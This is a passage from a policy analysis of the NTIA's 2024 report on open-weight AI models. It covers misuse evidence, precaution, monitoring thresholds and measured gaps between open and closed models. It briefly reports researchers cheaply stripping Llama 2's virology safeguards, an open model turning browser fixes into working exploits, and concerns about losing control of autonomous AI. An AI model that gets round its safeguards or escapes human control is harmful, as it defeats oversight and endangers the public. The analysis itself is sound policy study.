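Hackers' preference for proprietary models may also have been temporary. NTIA described American open models as less powerful than proprietary ones at the time, so hackers had a good reason to risk using a service that could monitor and ban them. They have less reason to take that risk when a model they can download is nearly as good.

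OpenAI itself once relied on a lack of observed misuse. It released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version, and told NTIA that it gained the confidence to publish the full weights because it "did not observe significant misuse effects" during that process. Yet it could not monitor people who ran the smaller versions on their own machines, just as Meta could not monitor users of Llama 2. The decision was defensible because the stakes were fairly low, but the same reasoning would be much less reassuring for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

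The best answer to the detection objection is that some misuse becomes visible without the developer's help. The Internet Watch Foundation finds AI-generated abuse images because people share them, and children report fake pictures of themselves. A mass-casualty attack would be even harder to overlook. So developers' inability to see their users matters more for detecting hacking or failed plots than for detecting an attack that kills many people.

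Even then, someone would have to connect the attack to an open-weight model. Investigators might need the attacker's computer or a confession, and they might not think to look for a model. The Llama 2 hacking case apparently rested partly on the style of some computer code, and the evidence about Boko Haram came from interviews with former members. So the public could know about a catastrophe without knowing that a model played a part in it.

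### How much a clean year can rule out

A simple calculation shows how much an empty record can reveal. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the danger of any real model.

Suppose that people use open-weight models to cause catastrophes at an average rate of *r* a year, and that these events are independent. Suppose also that each event has a probability *d* of entering the record, which requires someone to notice it and trace it to an open-weight model. The chance that the record is still empty after *T* years is then exp(−*rdT*). The table gives this chance for a single year.

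| True rate of catastrophes | Every event enters the record | Half do | One in ten do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| One a year | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| Five a year | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

A year with no recorded catastrophes would be very surprising if they happened five times a year and every one was recorded. But if they happened once a decade, nine years in ten would have none, and the record for those years would look the same as if the models were harmless.

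The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate *r*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an empty record would have a 5% chance. Since exp(−*rdT*) falls to 0.05 when *rdT* is about 3, the bound on *r* is about 3/(*dT*).

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, about a year before NTIA published its report. With *T* equal to 1, the empty record rules out rates above about three catastrophes a year if every event would have entered the record, and above six if only half would have. These limits are very weak. Two such catastrophes a year would be intolerable, yet at that rate the chance of the empty record of 2024 would have been about one in seven, even with perfect detection.

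If the record was still empty in early December 2026, nearly three and a half years after Llama 2's release, the bound falls to about 0.9 catastrophes a year with perfect detection, or 1.8 if only half of catastrophes are detected. Lowering it to one every ten years would take 30 years of an empty record with perfect detection.

Counting from the release of Llama 2 also credits newer models with a longer record than they have. Llama 3 had been public for little more than three months when the report appeared, so its own record could exclude only rates above about eleven a year. Lambert observed in 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, that little seemed to have changed. An empty record over one month, even with perfect detection, excludes only rates above 36 a year. Preparing an attack also takes time. If it takes six months, the first six months after a release provide almost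 no evidence, whatever the model can do.

The calculation can also show how far a clean year should change someone's mind. Take a person who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and assume that a harmless model causes no catastrophes and that every catastrophe enters the record. After an empty year, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

0.2 × exp(−*r*) / (0.2 × exp(−*r*) + 0.8).

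Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a year then passes without a catastrophe. If a dangerous model would cause five catastrophes a year on average, the person's estimate falls to about 0.2%. If it would cause one a year, the estimate falls to about 8%. If it would cause one every ten years, the estimate falls only to about 18%, so the person has learned almost nothing.

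The absence of catastrophic misuse partly supports advocates of open weights. Anyone who expected frequent catastrophes soon after the release of Llama 2 should have become much less confident by July 2024. But most proposals for restricting weights are motivated by fear of a rare event with enormous consequences, and the record provided almost no evidence about how likely such an event is.

A test of the model can provide much stronger evidence than an empty record. Suppose a test correctly flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If a model passes, the same 20% belief falls to about 5%, a drop that would take about 15 empty years if danger means one catastrophe a decade. If the model fails, the belief rises to about 67%. No existing test for weapons-related abilities has a known accuracy, because nobody has a set of proven catastrophic models to check it against.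 Still, the comparison suggests that even a mediocre test provides stronger evidence than several more years without an attack.

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the rate is constant. The rate depends on how many people want to cause a catastrophe and on what the models can do, so a single capable group could change it. It would also change if developers released much better models, and the early years of the record would then be a poor guide to the current danger.

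### New models with no record

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made this last point to NTIA about biology. It called the biological capabilities of current open models "a poor proxy" for those of future ones and wanted the United States to plan for future models "rather than wait" for them. Developers were building larger models, and the supply of biological data was growing quickly.

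Users could also add abilities cheaply. The centre described how researchers had trained the open-weight Mistral 7B on all the open-access papers in the medical database PubMed. They reported that the result, BioMistral, outperformed existing open medical models. Another team spent $200 on computing power to remove Llama 2 70B's safeguards against answering questions about virology, and stated in its prompts that the user was planning to release a bioweapon. Neither project hurt anyone or proved that the altered model would make an attack easier, but both showed things people could do with open weights that a list of past attacks would have left out.

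Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security raised a similar concern about hacking in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024). He accepted that AI models had not yet shown sophisticated offensive abilities. He said one reason was that the most useful training data, such as working exploits and records of how hackers developed them, was mostly not public. A government with its own collection could fine-tune an open model on it, so Withers wanted the United States to check regularly whether its adversaries held such data.

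If this explanation is right, the absence of catastrophic cyberattacks is partly because other attackers lacked data that some states already had. The record would then be a poor guide to what a well-equipped state could do with a better model. The argument is plausible, but it makes the danger harder to test because outsiders do not know what data those states hold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) concentrated on the risk that people might lose control of powerful autonomous AI systems, a danger with even less of a record. NTIA called this risk "as-yet speculative" and judged that research on AI agents was at too early a stage for a meaningful discussion. Systems that lack the abilities needed to escape human control cannot do so, and the absence of such an event in 2024 was therefore no evidence about systems that might have those abilities.

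All these arguments depend on predictions, which can also be wrong. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked for better ways to monitor AI and forecast when highly capable systems might arrive. Estimates at the time of how far open models lagged behind closed ones varied considerably. In passages that NTIA quoted, the Center for AI Policy put the lag at about a year and a half, while the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

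Withers thought the gap between open and closed models might widen because training was becoming more expensive, leading companies were publishing less about their methods, and high-quality public data was becoming scarce. Closed models were also getting cheaper, which removed one of the main attractions of open ones. These reasons were sensible, but by 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* put the gap at less than a year. A government that had relied on the gap widening would have had less time than it expected.

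Forecasts are therefore a weak basis for restricting models. But leaving future weights unrestricted because earlier models caused no recorded catastrophe also relies on a forecast that the next model will be similar enough to the last, and the evidence for that forecast is no better.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

Uncertainty matters more when a mistake is permanent. Withers described the release of weights as "effectively irreversible", because nobody can recall them if people later discover a worrying ability or new techniques that unlock one. A model could pass every test available at release and become more dangerous later, as users learn to fine-tune it better or connect it to new tools.

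A mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release. If a developer withholds a model for six months and it turns out to be harmless, the developer can then publish the weights, and the public has lost only six months of use. If the developer publishes a model that turns out to be dangerous, the public may face the danger indefinitely. This favours caution even when a model is probably harmless, if the possible harm is large enough.

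The Center for AI Policy drew the firmest conclusion from this: the weights of "high-risk AI models" should be kept from becoming widely available. Such a rule would apply before anyone had used the model to cause harm, so it would have to depend on what the model could do, which makes defining high risk the hardest part of the proposal.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed preparing controls without imposing them yet. It wanted policy to concentrate on models that could lead to a pandemic by making it much easier either to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new or enhanced biological agents.

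The centre thought the Department of Commerce could conceivably use its existing export control powers to stop someone posting the weights of such a model. The United States has used export controls against biological weapons for more than 70 years. Despite the name, these controls can also cover technical information shared within the country, and in rare and controversial cases the government has used them to prevent the publication of software.

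But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also saw legal and practical warnings in earlier attempts to control open software. The Australia Group, through which governments coordinate their controls on biological and chemical weapons, exempts software in the public domain. Its members would probably have to change that exemption before they could control published weights. The center wanted NTIA to work out in advance which capabilities would justify controls, how narrow the controls could be, and whether similar models would be available from countries beyond US control.

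This position is close to NTIA's, and the agency quoted in an endnote the centre's refusal to recommend immediate controls. The two differ in emphasis. The centre thought the danger was already grave enough to justify having specific controls ready, whereas NTIA mostly left the legal work for later. A government that waits for complete evidence before drafting rules will act later than one that has them ready.

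NTIA also quoted a commenter, Anthony Barrett, who wanted developers to release models in stages. They would first offer a model through a service they controlled, and publish the weights only if "no substantial risks or harms have emerged over a sufficient time period" and they were confident enough in how they managed the risks. Barrett also thought independent researchers could examine a model safely without the developer publishing it.

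Barrett's proposal also relies on an empty record, but a better one, because during the first stage the developer can see what users are doing and can still change its mind. If a developer could detect every catastrophic misuse and saw none in three months, it could rule out rates above 12 a year. Lowering that limit to one a year would take three years, which few companies would accept. The first stage can therefore reveal common kinds of misuse, but it cannot establish that a rare catastrophe will not happen.

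An attacker might also avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights. The model's behavior on a service with safeguards doesn't show what it will do without them. Developers can partly make up for this by testing the model before they release the weights. OpenAI told NTIA that tests of an open-weight model should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious user could modify it, including by fine-tuning.

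Other commenters doubted that withholding weights would gain much time. Hugging Face said that a comparable open model had followed every prominent closed model of recent years. OpenAI also expected the abilities of the leading models of 2024 to become widespread eventually, whatever any one company did. If they are right, withholding weights mainly postpones the danger, and the delay is much more valuable if people use it to prepare.

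The *International AI Safety Report* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may burden useful technology to prevent a harm that would never have happened, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Open weights make the dilemma worse because the mistake of waiting too long is so hard to reverse.

### What a restriction would cost and prevent

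Defenders of open models replied that restrictions are certain to do immediate damage, while the harm they are meant to prevent may never occur. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, argued that restrictions would slow innovation, reduce competition and make the United States less competitive, without ultimately reducing the risks. It wanted officials to learn from earlier disputes over technologies such as encryption and to base policy on evidence. The software company Databricks went further in a comment that NTIA quoted, saying that the biggest risks it saw were those a prohibition would create.

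Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NTIA that academic laboratories had developed most biological design tools and published them openly. Many academics lack the time, money and equipment to run an online service instead. A rule against publishing weights might therefore stop some of them from sharing their tools at all, even if it allowed controlled access.

Researchers still had similar worries two years later. In July 2026, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). By then, restricting foreign weights could harm American research as much as restricting domestic ones.

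But the existence of these harms is more certain than their size. NTIA wrote that the harm would depend on the type and extent of the restriction, and that narrow restrictions might do less harm than broad ones. Databricks and the Center for Data Innovation made their strongest case against broad rules, while Johns Hopkins was considering a narrow one.

The companies that campaign against restrictions also differ on when restrictions should come. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* reports that several technology companies signed an open letter in 2026 against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. OpenAI added its support later, while Anthropic and Google did not appear on the list. Calling a restriction premature suggests that a later time would be better. If a model is about to become public, that time may pass before the evidence arrives.

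The objection that other countries would publish similar models anyway is harder to answer. NTIA accepted that if they did, the risks would persist whatever the United States decided. The objection has become stronger as Chinese developers have caught up.

Another invented example shows how much a restriction's value depends on whether foreign models replace the blocked ones. Suppose there is an 18% chance that a type of model is dangerous, that a dangerous one leads to a catastrophe every ten years, and that each catastrophe costs $100 billion. The expected loss is then about $1.8 billion a year. A restriction that prevented half of it would be worth $0.9 billion a year, before counting its own costs. If foreign models replaced most of the blocked ones and the restriction prevented only a tenth of the loss, it would be worth less than $0.2 billion a year.

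In the earlier calculation, a year without a catastrophe reduced the chance of danger only from 20% to 18%, and the expected loss from $2 billion to $1.8 billion. In this example, the case for restricting models depends far more on what other countries do than on the lack of recorded catastrophes. An opponent of an American restriction in 2026 would therefore have had a stronger argument in the supply of Chinese models than in the absence of an attack.

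Withers suggested a compromise that took foreign competition into account. While the United States was ahead, it could encourage the spread of models that matched or slightly exceeded Chinese ones, and discourage the release of its most advanced models. This restraint would sacrifice little, since it would withhold only models that were not yet available elsewhere. However, the level of danger the United States tolerated would rise whenever China released a better model, much as NTIA's own baseline rises with each release.

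### Limits on precaution

If a possible catastrophe were enough to justify a ban, a government could ban almost anything, because nobody can prove that a future search engine, a biology textbook or a closed model will never help a terrorist. OpenAI said of catastrophic risks that "we can't rule them out, nor be certain they're imminent", and the same will probably be true of every major model for years. A rule that required certainty that a model is safe would never allow a release. It would also leave out of account the lives that open models might save, for example by speeding up medical research.

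This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of safety, but few of the submissions demanded it. Most limited precaution in some way. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted rules for the "highest-consequence and best-supported safety concerns", and accepted that vaccine developers and other scientists might need access even to models with dangerous abilities. In a passage NTIA quoted, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group supported making some technologies widely available while allowing for access controls where safety and security required them.

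OpenAI thought developers should assess the catastrophic risks of models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, and add safeguards if the risk is high. It considered catastrophic risks from cheap models much less likely, and assessing those models could use up a substantial share of their budgets and discourage small developers.

The two limits can conflict. Johns Hopkins was worried about biological design tools such as Evo, which has seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models. A rule based on the cost of training could miss a specialised tool that does one dangerous thing well, while one based on dangerous abilities would catch it, but someone would have to pay for the test. Neither limit is unreasonable, and both refute the claim that precaution must be unlimited.

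### Defending further downstream

Some defenders of open models would rather protect the targets of misuse than control the weights. NTIA told officials to consider whether each risk was "better addressed with interventions in downstream pathways", and cited an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called *AI safety is not a model property*. Misuse could be stopped at these later steps because a phishing email has to get through a filter, and someone who wants to make a virus may have to order genetic material from a company.

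OpenAI gave several examples of such defences. Operators of critical infrastructure could get early access to new models and use them to improve their security. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more thoroughly, and public health systems could get better at detecting new outbreaks. If a model turned out to pose severe risks, its developer could hold off on a wide release until it had warned the people who might have to deal with the consequences. OpenAI compared this to how security researchers keep a software flaw secret until others have had time to repair it.

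These measures have a large advantage over restrictions on weights because they also protect people against misuse of closed, leaked and foreign models, and against attackers who use no AI. They are therefore the best answer to foreign releases, and people on both sides of the open-weights debate can support them.

But many downstream defences take years to build, while a developer can publish a model in an afternoon. These defences also need a point at which someone can intervene. Suppliers can screen DNA orders, which works only if most of them take part, but a person who makes abuse images at home does not have to order anything. For harms without such a point, protecting the targets cannot fully replace control over the model.

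OpenAI connected the two approaches. It wrote that if scientists determined that a future model would pose severe risks, releasing it more safely might depend on making society more resilient, because malicious users can often remove safeguards from the weights. On this view, a temporary delay is useful mainly for preparing defences. It is also easier to justify than a permanent ban, because the developer can end it when specific defences are in place.

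### Who has to prove what

Several of these disagreements are about facts. People could in principle find out how much a model helps an attacker, how often investigators would trace an attack to open weights, how quickly foreign developers catch up, and how much research a given restriction would prevent. Better tests and records would bring the two sides closer on these questions.

Even if everyone accepted the same facts, they would still disagree about what should happen while the answers are unknown and who has to supply those answers. The submissions and the NTIA report set quite different standards.

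| Source | Decision | What someone has to show first |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA | Restricting access to a model | Significant evidence of risk |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Preparing controls | A reasonable probability that open models could help people make biological weapons |
| OpenAI | Releasing a very expensive model | An assessment of catastrophic risk, with safeguards if the risk is high |
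| Anthony Barrett | Publishing weights | No substantial harm during a limited release, and enough confidence in risk management |

When nobody has any evidence, NTIA's standard lets the developer publish the weights, while Barrett's keeps them private because the developer must first justify publishing. The empty record of July 2024 could therefore be a reason for openness only to people who had already assumed that openness was the default.

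That assumption is defensible, because governments in free societies usually have to justify a prohibition. It is also reasonable to ask more of someone about to do something irreversible that could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. More data on misuse will not settle which principle should prevail, though it could show how much is at stake.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence developers produce. A developer that can release a model unless someone else shows it is dangerous has little reason to look hard for dangers. A developer that has to show its model is safe enough will pay for tests, but will be tempted to choose easy ones. Under either rule, the tests are more informative if someone other than the developer designs them.

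Different measures can require different standards of evidence. A ban on publishing weights is costly and may need strong evidence. An assessment before release is much cheaper, at most a small fraction of the development cost of the largest models by OpenAI's account, so a modest suspicion can justify it. Meta's position in 2024, that it was premature even to require specific measurements, held the gathering of evidence to a standard better suited to a ban.

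## The monitoring conditions attached to the recommendation

NTIA attached a monitoring programme to its advice so that the government could reconsider open weights without waiting for a catastrophe. Under the programme, the government would collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the results. Much of the evidence would come from tests of what models can do, so the government could restrict a type of model that nobody had ever misused.

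### Collecting evidence

NTIA wanted the government to standardise the testing and auditing of AI models, and to encourage audits of some closed models, or require them where it had the legal authority. It was most interested in closed models that were more capable than the best open ones, because they previewed what open models would soon do. It called measurements of these models leading indicators, meaning signs of a danger that open models do not yet pose but will. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already planned to test leading models before and after release. NTIA also wanted independent researchers to have access to some closed models.

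NTIA also proposed testing some open models before their developers published the weights. The government would choose which models to test and publish as much of the results as it could. Outsiders usually cannot study an open model until it is too late for restrictions to work, which is a weakness of the marginal risk test that earlier testing would help with. But NTIA did not say whether a developer would have to wait for the results, or what would happen if the model did badly.

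Alongside the tests, the government would do its own research and fund other people's, including on how AI affects human behaviour. It would use all this to maintain a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have three things attached to it:

- one or more leading indicators
- a threshold for each indicator
- a set of policies that might reduce the risk

NTIA's examples of indicators included technical ones, such as how well AI agents can manipulate their surroundings, and social ones, such as how many people use a system or how easily someone can buy the materials for a weapon, but no counts of past attacks.

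### Evaluating it

Officials would then compare the indicators with their thresholds, one sector or use at a time. When an indicator reached its threshold, the government "should consider intervening". In its fact sheet, NTIA similarly described thresholds as signalling "a potential change in policy". Officials would therefore have to consider a response, but could decide against one.

NTIA left the thresholds for later and listed ten factors that might go into them. Some were simple quantities, such as the number of parameters or the computing power used in training, which NTIA considered good enough for initial screening. Others were harder to measure, including the confidentiality of the training data, the number of people using the model, and the model's ability to do things nobody had trained it to do. NTIA did not rank the factors because it expected their importance to vary from case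 to case.

In an endnote, NTIA explained why people could disagree even about whether a rule should be changed to cover more models or fewer. If training a powerful model becomes cheap, it may become impossible to enforce a rule against everyone who can train one, which is a reason to cover fewer models. But if models of a given size keep getting more capable, a rule has to cover smaller models to address the same danger.

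### Acting on it

The government would consider intervening once models crossed the thresholds "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". Elsewhere in the report, NTIA wrote "sufficiently outweigh". It defined neither phrase, and the two could lead to different decisions about a model whose risks only slightly exceeded its benefits.

The strictest intervention could bar the public from using a model at all, even through a website. The government could instead forbid only the publication of weights, limit access to approved users, or order hosting sites not to carry restricted models. NTIA thought that restrictions triggered by what a model does, such as evading human control, would face fewer legal challenges than restrictions on expression, though courts would have to decide which kind a given restriction was.

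In many cases, NTIA expected the most effective measures to come downstream of the weights, such as controls on physical materials, better filters for phishing emails and limits on access to datasets about weapons. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's work, the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes in an October 2026 experiment. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The government can no longer recall GLM-5.3, but browser makers can act downstream by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

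### The decision table

In an appendix, NTIA showed how the steps might fit together for one risk, which is that AI models could let more people make a weapon or let them do it in smaller teams. The two indicators are the level of education someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help and the difficulty of getting the materials. To measure them, experts would first red-team the most advanced open and closed models to see how much extra help each model gave and whether it suggested materials that were easier to buy.

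The numbers in the table stand for these options:

- 0: do nothing
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model
- 2: restrict access to specific materials
- 3: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models with certain kinds of data, such as biological or chemical data

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
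|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Unregulated specialty supplier | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Lightly regulated specialty supplier | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Heavily regulated specialty supplier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

NTIA worked through one example, in which someone with a specialised master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon from unrestricted materials sold by a specialty supplier. In that case, NTIA said, the government should consider restricting either the relevant models and weights or the materials.

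If the government chose to regulate the materials but only had suppliers track purchases, the case would move down one row, where the options are the same. If it licensed buyers and sellers, the case would move to the bottom row, where the table lists no further action, and the government could leave the weights unrestricted. But if a later model helped a hobbyist make the same weapon, heavy regulation of the materials would no longer be enough, and only option 1 would remain. In this example, controls on materials can replace controls on models only while making the weapon takes considerable expertise.

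The table does not take into account whether any misuse has been recorded. An agency could reach any of the cells through laboratory tests and a survey of suppliers, even if no attack had taken place. Advocates who cited the lack of a catastrophe as a reason not to restrict open weights were therefore relying on a factor that NTIA's own example does not include.

The table also departs from the marginal risk test, because it applies whether or not an open model gives more help than a closed one, and option 1 covers both. If a closed chatbot and an open model enabled the same hobbyist, the danger would not count under the marginal risk test because both models pose it, but under the table the government would consider restricting both.

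Anyone using the table would first have to decide what it means for a model to "enable" someone. In the 2025 laboratory trial, a few novices completed the core tasks with AI, but about as many did so without it. The table includes no success rate for deciding whether such a result belongs in the first column or in none. NTIA intended the appendix to illustrate how decisions "might work", and left the actual thresholds to experts on each risk and to the agencies already monitoring those risks.

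### The policymaking runway in 2024

NTIA asked the government to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between leading closed models gaining an ability and open-weight models gaining it. Restrictions work best before open-weight models have the ability.

The Center for AI Policy used benchmark scores to estimate that open models take about 18 months to catch up with closed ones. Unlearn.AI estimated six to 12 months, based on how people rated the models' answers, but expected open models to take longer in specialised fields.

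Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, argued that the gap between open and closed models was shrinking. By its count, the open model GPT-J took about 28 months to approach GPT-2, while Llama 2 70B took only about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. The first figure is misleading because OpenAI had published the full weights of GPT-2 by the end of 2019, long before GPT-J appeared. The second comparison is more reasonable, though GPT-3.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model when Llama 2 came out.

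Other commenters doubted that anyone could predict the gap. EleutherAI pointed out that open models depended on funding from a few wealthy backers who might withdraw it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested asking developers about their plans, but conceded that developers might refuse to answer. NTIA settled on "months or years", which is too vague to plan around.

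### The runway in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the gap much more carefully, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and put it at four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model available. They then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better, and counted the days since.

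This test is lenient because an open model can count as having caught up with a slightly lower score. When the researchers required a higher score, the average rose to six months. An earlier analysis published by Epoch AI in October 2025 had found an average of three months, so the gap had not shrunk on this measure.

Government testers have used their own methods. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, uses a statistical model to combine results from several benchmarks and estimate how capable each AI model is and how difficult each task is. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes giving models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI also had them attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it thought would take a human expert about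 20 hours.

The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a simpler method, matching an open model to the earliest closed model with the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Several of these measurements cover the same two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) and GLM-5.2 (June 2026). CAISI's overall results come from its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

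| Measurement | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall abilities | About 8 months | About 6 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was two or eight months behind, depending on who measured it and how. Part of the difference comes from the tests used. Developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI cited evidence that open models do worse on private ones.

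CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. On a public test of software engineering, the model scored 75%, close to the 81% scored by GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model. On CAISI's own private test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private test may be harder in ways that favour closed models, but a government that relied on public benchmarks could believe it had less time than it did.

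The gap also depends on the ability being tested. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights later that month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the leading American models in a test of building websites and app interfaces, and that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed "significantly below" the newest leading models at hacking. Policymakers could therefore have several months to respond to some abilities of a newly released model and almost no time to respond to others.

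The best evidence is on hacking. In July 2026, AISI reported a gap of four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI found a gap of about four months for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI published the most recent estimate, six to seven months, on 16 October and ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. These studies used different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap had widened since July.

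AISI warned against applying its results to other abilities. The runway could be longer or shorter for help with biological weapons, the danger for which NTIA's table would matter most.

### What a government can do in six months

A runway of a few months before open models match closed ones is short compared with how long governments usually take to act. NTIA's review took nine months from the executive order to the report and produced only advice. With a six-month runway, an open model could have matched the closed models of October 2023 before NTIA published its report.

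Suppose a closed model comes out with a dangerous new ability, and the government takes one month to test it, two to decide whether it has crossed a threshold, and three to consult the public and bring a rule into force. If open models take 18 months to gain the same ability, as the Center for AI Policy estimated in 2024, the government finishes a year early. If they take six months, the government finishes just as they gain the ability, and if they take four, it finishes two months too late.

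The testing need not take long. CAISI dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release, though the weights were already public by then. To inform a restriction, the tests have to cover closed models and measure what they can do without safeguards, since an open equivalent may have none. CAISI did part of this when it compared GLM-5.2 with closed models. It tested several of them with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, but left in place the refusals trained into the models.

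By testing closed models before release, the government could start preparing for a new ability before the public knows it exists. Companies sometimes finish a powerful model long before releasing it, or never release it. Epoch AI gave this as another reason its estimate might be too low, since it counted only models with enough public test results.

Officials can save more time by making decisions in advance. If they have already chosen a threshold and drafted a rule, they need only check whether a model has crossed the threshold. In the invented timetable, this could save most of the five months spent on decisions and rule-making. This is the strongest argument for NTIA's design, but it depends on someone setting the thresholds before a dangerous model appears.

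Officials also cannot know how long open models will take to match a particular ability of closed models until they have matched it. The measured gaps show only how long past matches took. AISI cautioned that its findings did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. An average of six months could include one ability that open models match in two months and another that takes them a year.

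AISI described the gap between closed and open models mainly as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable tools without the same safeguards. Even a well-prepared US government might not be able to use that time to restrict weights, because the leading open models in these comparisons came from Chinese companies.

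Cost, as well as capability, affects when those tools become a problem. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but at that price an attacker could afford many more attempts. A threshold based only on the best score would not account for this difference in cost.

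### Who was supposed to do the work

NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity for much of this work, and a significant part of the recommendation was to build it. The work would require technical specialists, social scientists, lawyers and foreign policy experts, as well as secure storage for sensitive research. NTIA warned that, besides the cost to the government, the obligations on companies could burden small ones most.

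The recommendations do not include a budget or name an agency to lead the programme. Most refer only to "the federal government" or "the U.S. government". The report mentions the AI Safety Institute as an example of an agency doing relevant tests, and its appendix refers to "the government agency responsible for managing the risk scenario" without identifying it. The report sets no deadline for drawing up the portfolio of risks and no binding threshold.

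Some of this vagueness was reasonable. NTIA could advise the President but could not give itself money or assign work to other departments, and specialists should set the thresholds for biological weapons. But NTIA could still have recommended a lead agency and a deadline, as the executive order that commissioned the review had done when it gave the Commerce Department 270 days to complete it.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and GitHub had both asked for a clearer definition of which abilities would count against open release. NTIA's framework allowed for such a definition but left officials to write it later.

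Part of the programme also depended on an executive order that a later president could cancel without asking Congress. Executive Order 14110 required developers of certain models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, and NTIA counted this requirement as progress.

NTIA advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted and to monitor them. Monitoring required action, money and staff, none of which was needed to leave the weights unrestricted. If nobody did the monitoring, the weights would remain available anyway.

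## What later policy did with the record and the monitoring conditions

NTIA's monitoring programme lost part of its legal basis less than six months after the agency published its report. American officials still tested a series of open-weight models over the next two years, and by late 2026 they had a fairly good idea of what the leading ones could do. But no agency appears to have published the thresholds NTIA wanted for turning test results into decisions. When the federal government began restricting open-weight models, it singled out Chinese ones, mostly for reasons other than the misuse that the 2024 review examined.

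### After Executive Order 14110

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NTIA's advice was not binding, so there was nothing in it to repeal. In practice, the revocation ended companies' duty to tell the government about very large training runs, how they protected the resulting weights and how the models did in safety tests. The order had imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order.

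The lack of a reporting duty mattered for open weights because NTIA had wanted to use the leading closed models as an early warning. Without that duty, the government could learn only what developers agreed to show it or what it found by testing models that were already available.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. In October Biden issued a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main contact for such voluntary tests and required it to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. NTIA had not named an agency to lead the monitoring, and this memorandum came closest to doing so, although it dealt with advanced AI in general. By the end of the year the institute and its British counterpart had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before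 release. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development.

NIST, the institute's parent body, was also writing guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The first draft came out four days before NTIA's report and the second in January 2025. The guidance asked developers to predict how people might misuse a planned model, measure the risk before release and hold the model back if they could not manage that risk. It was voluntary and let each developer decide how much risk was tolerable, so it could make developers' procedures more alike while their risk limits still differed.

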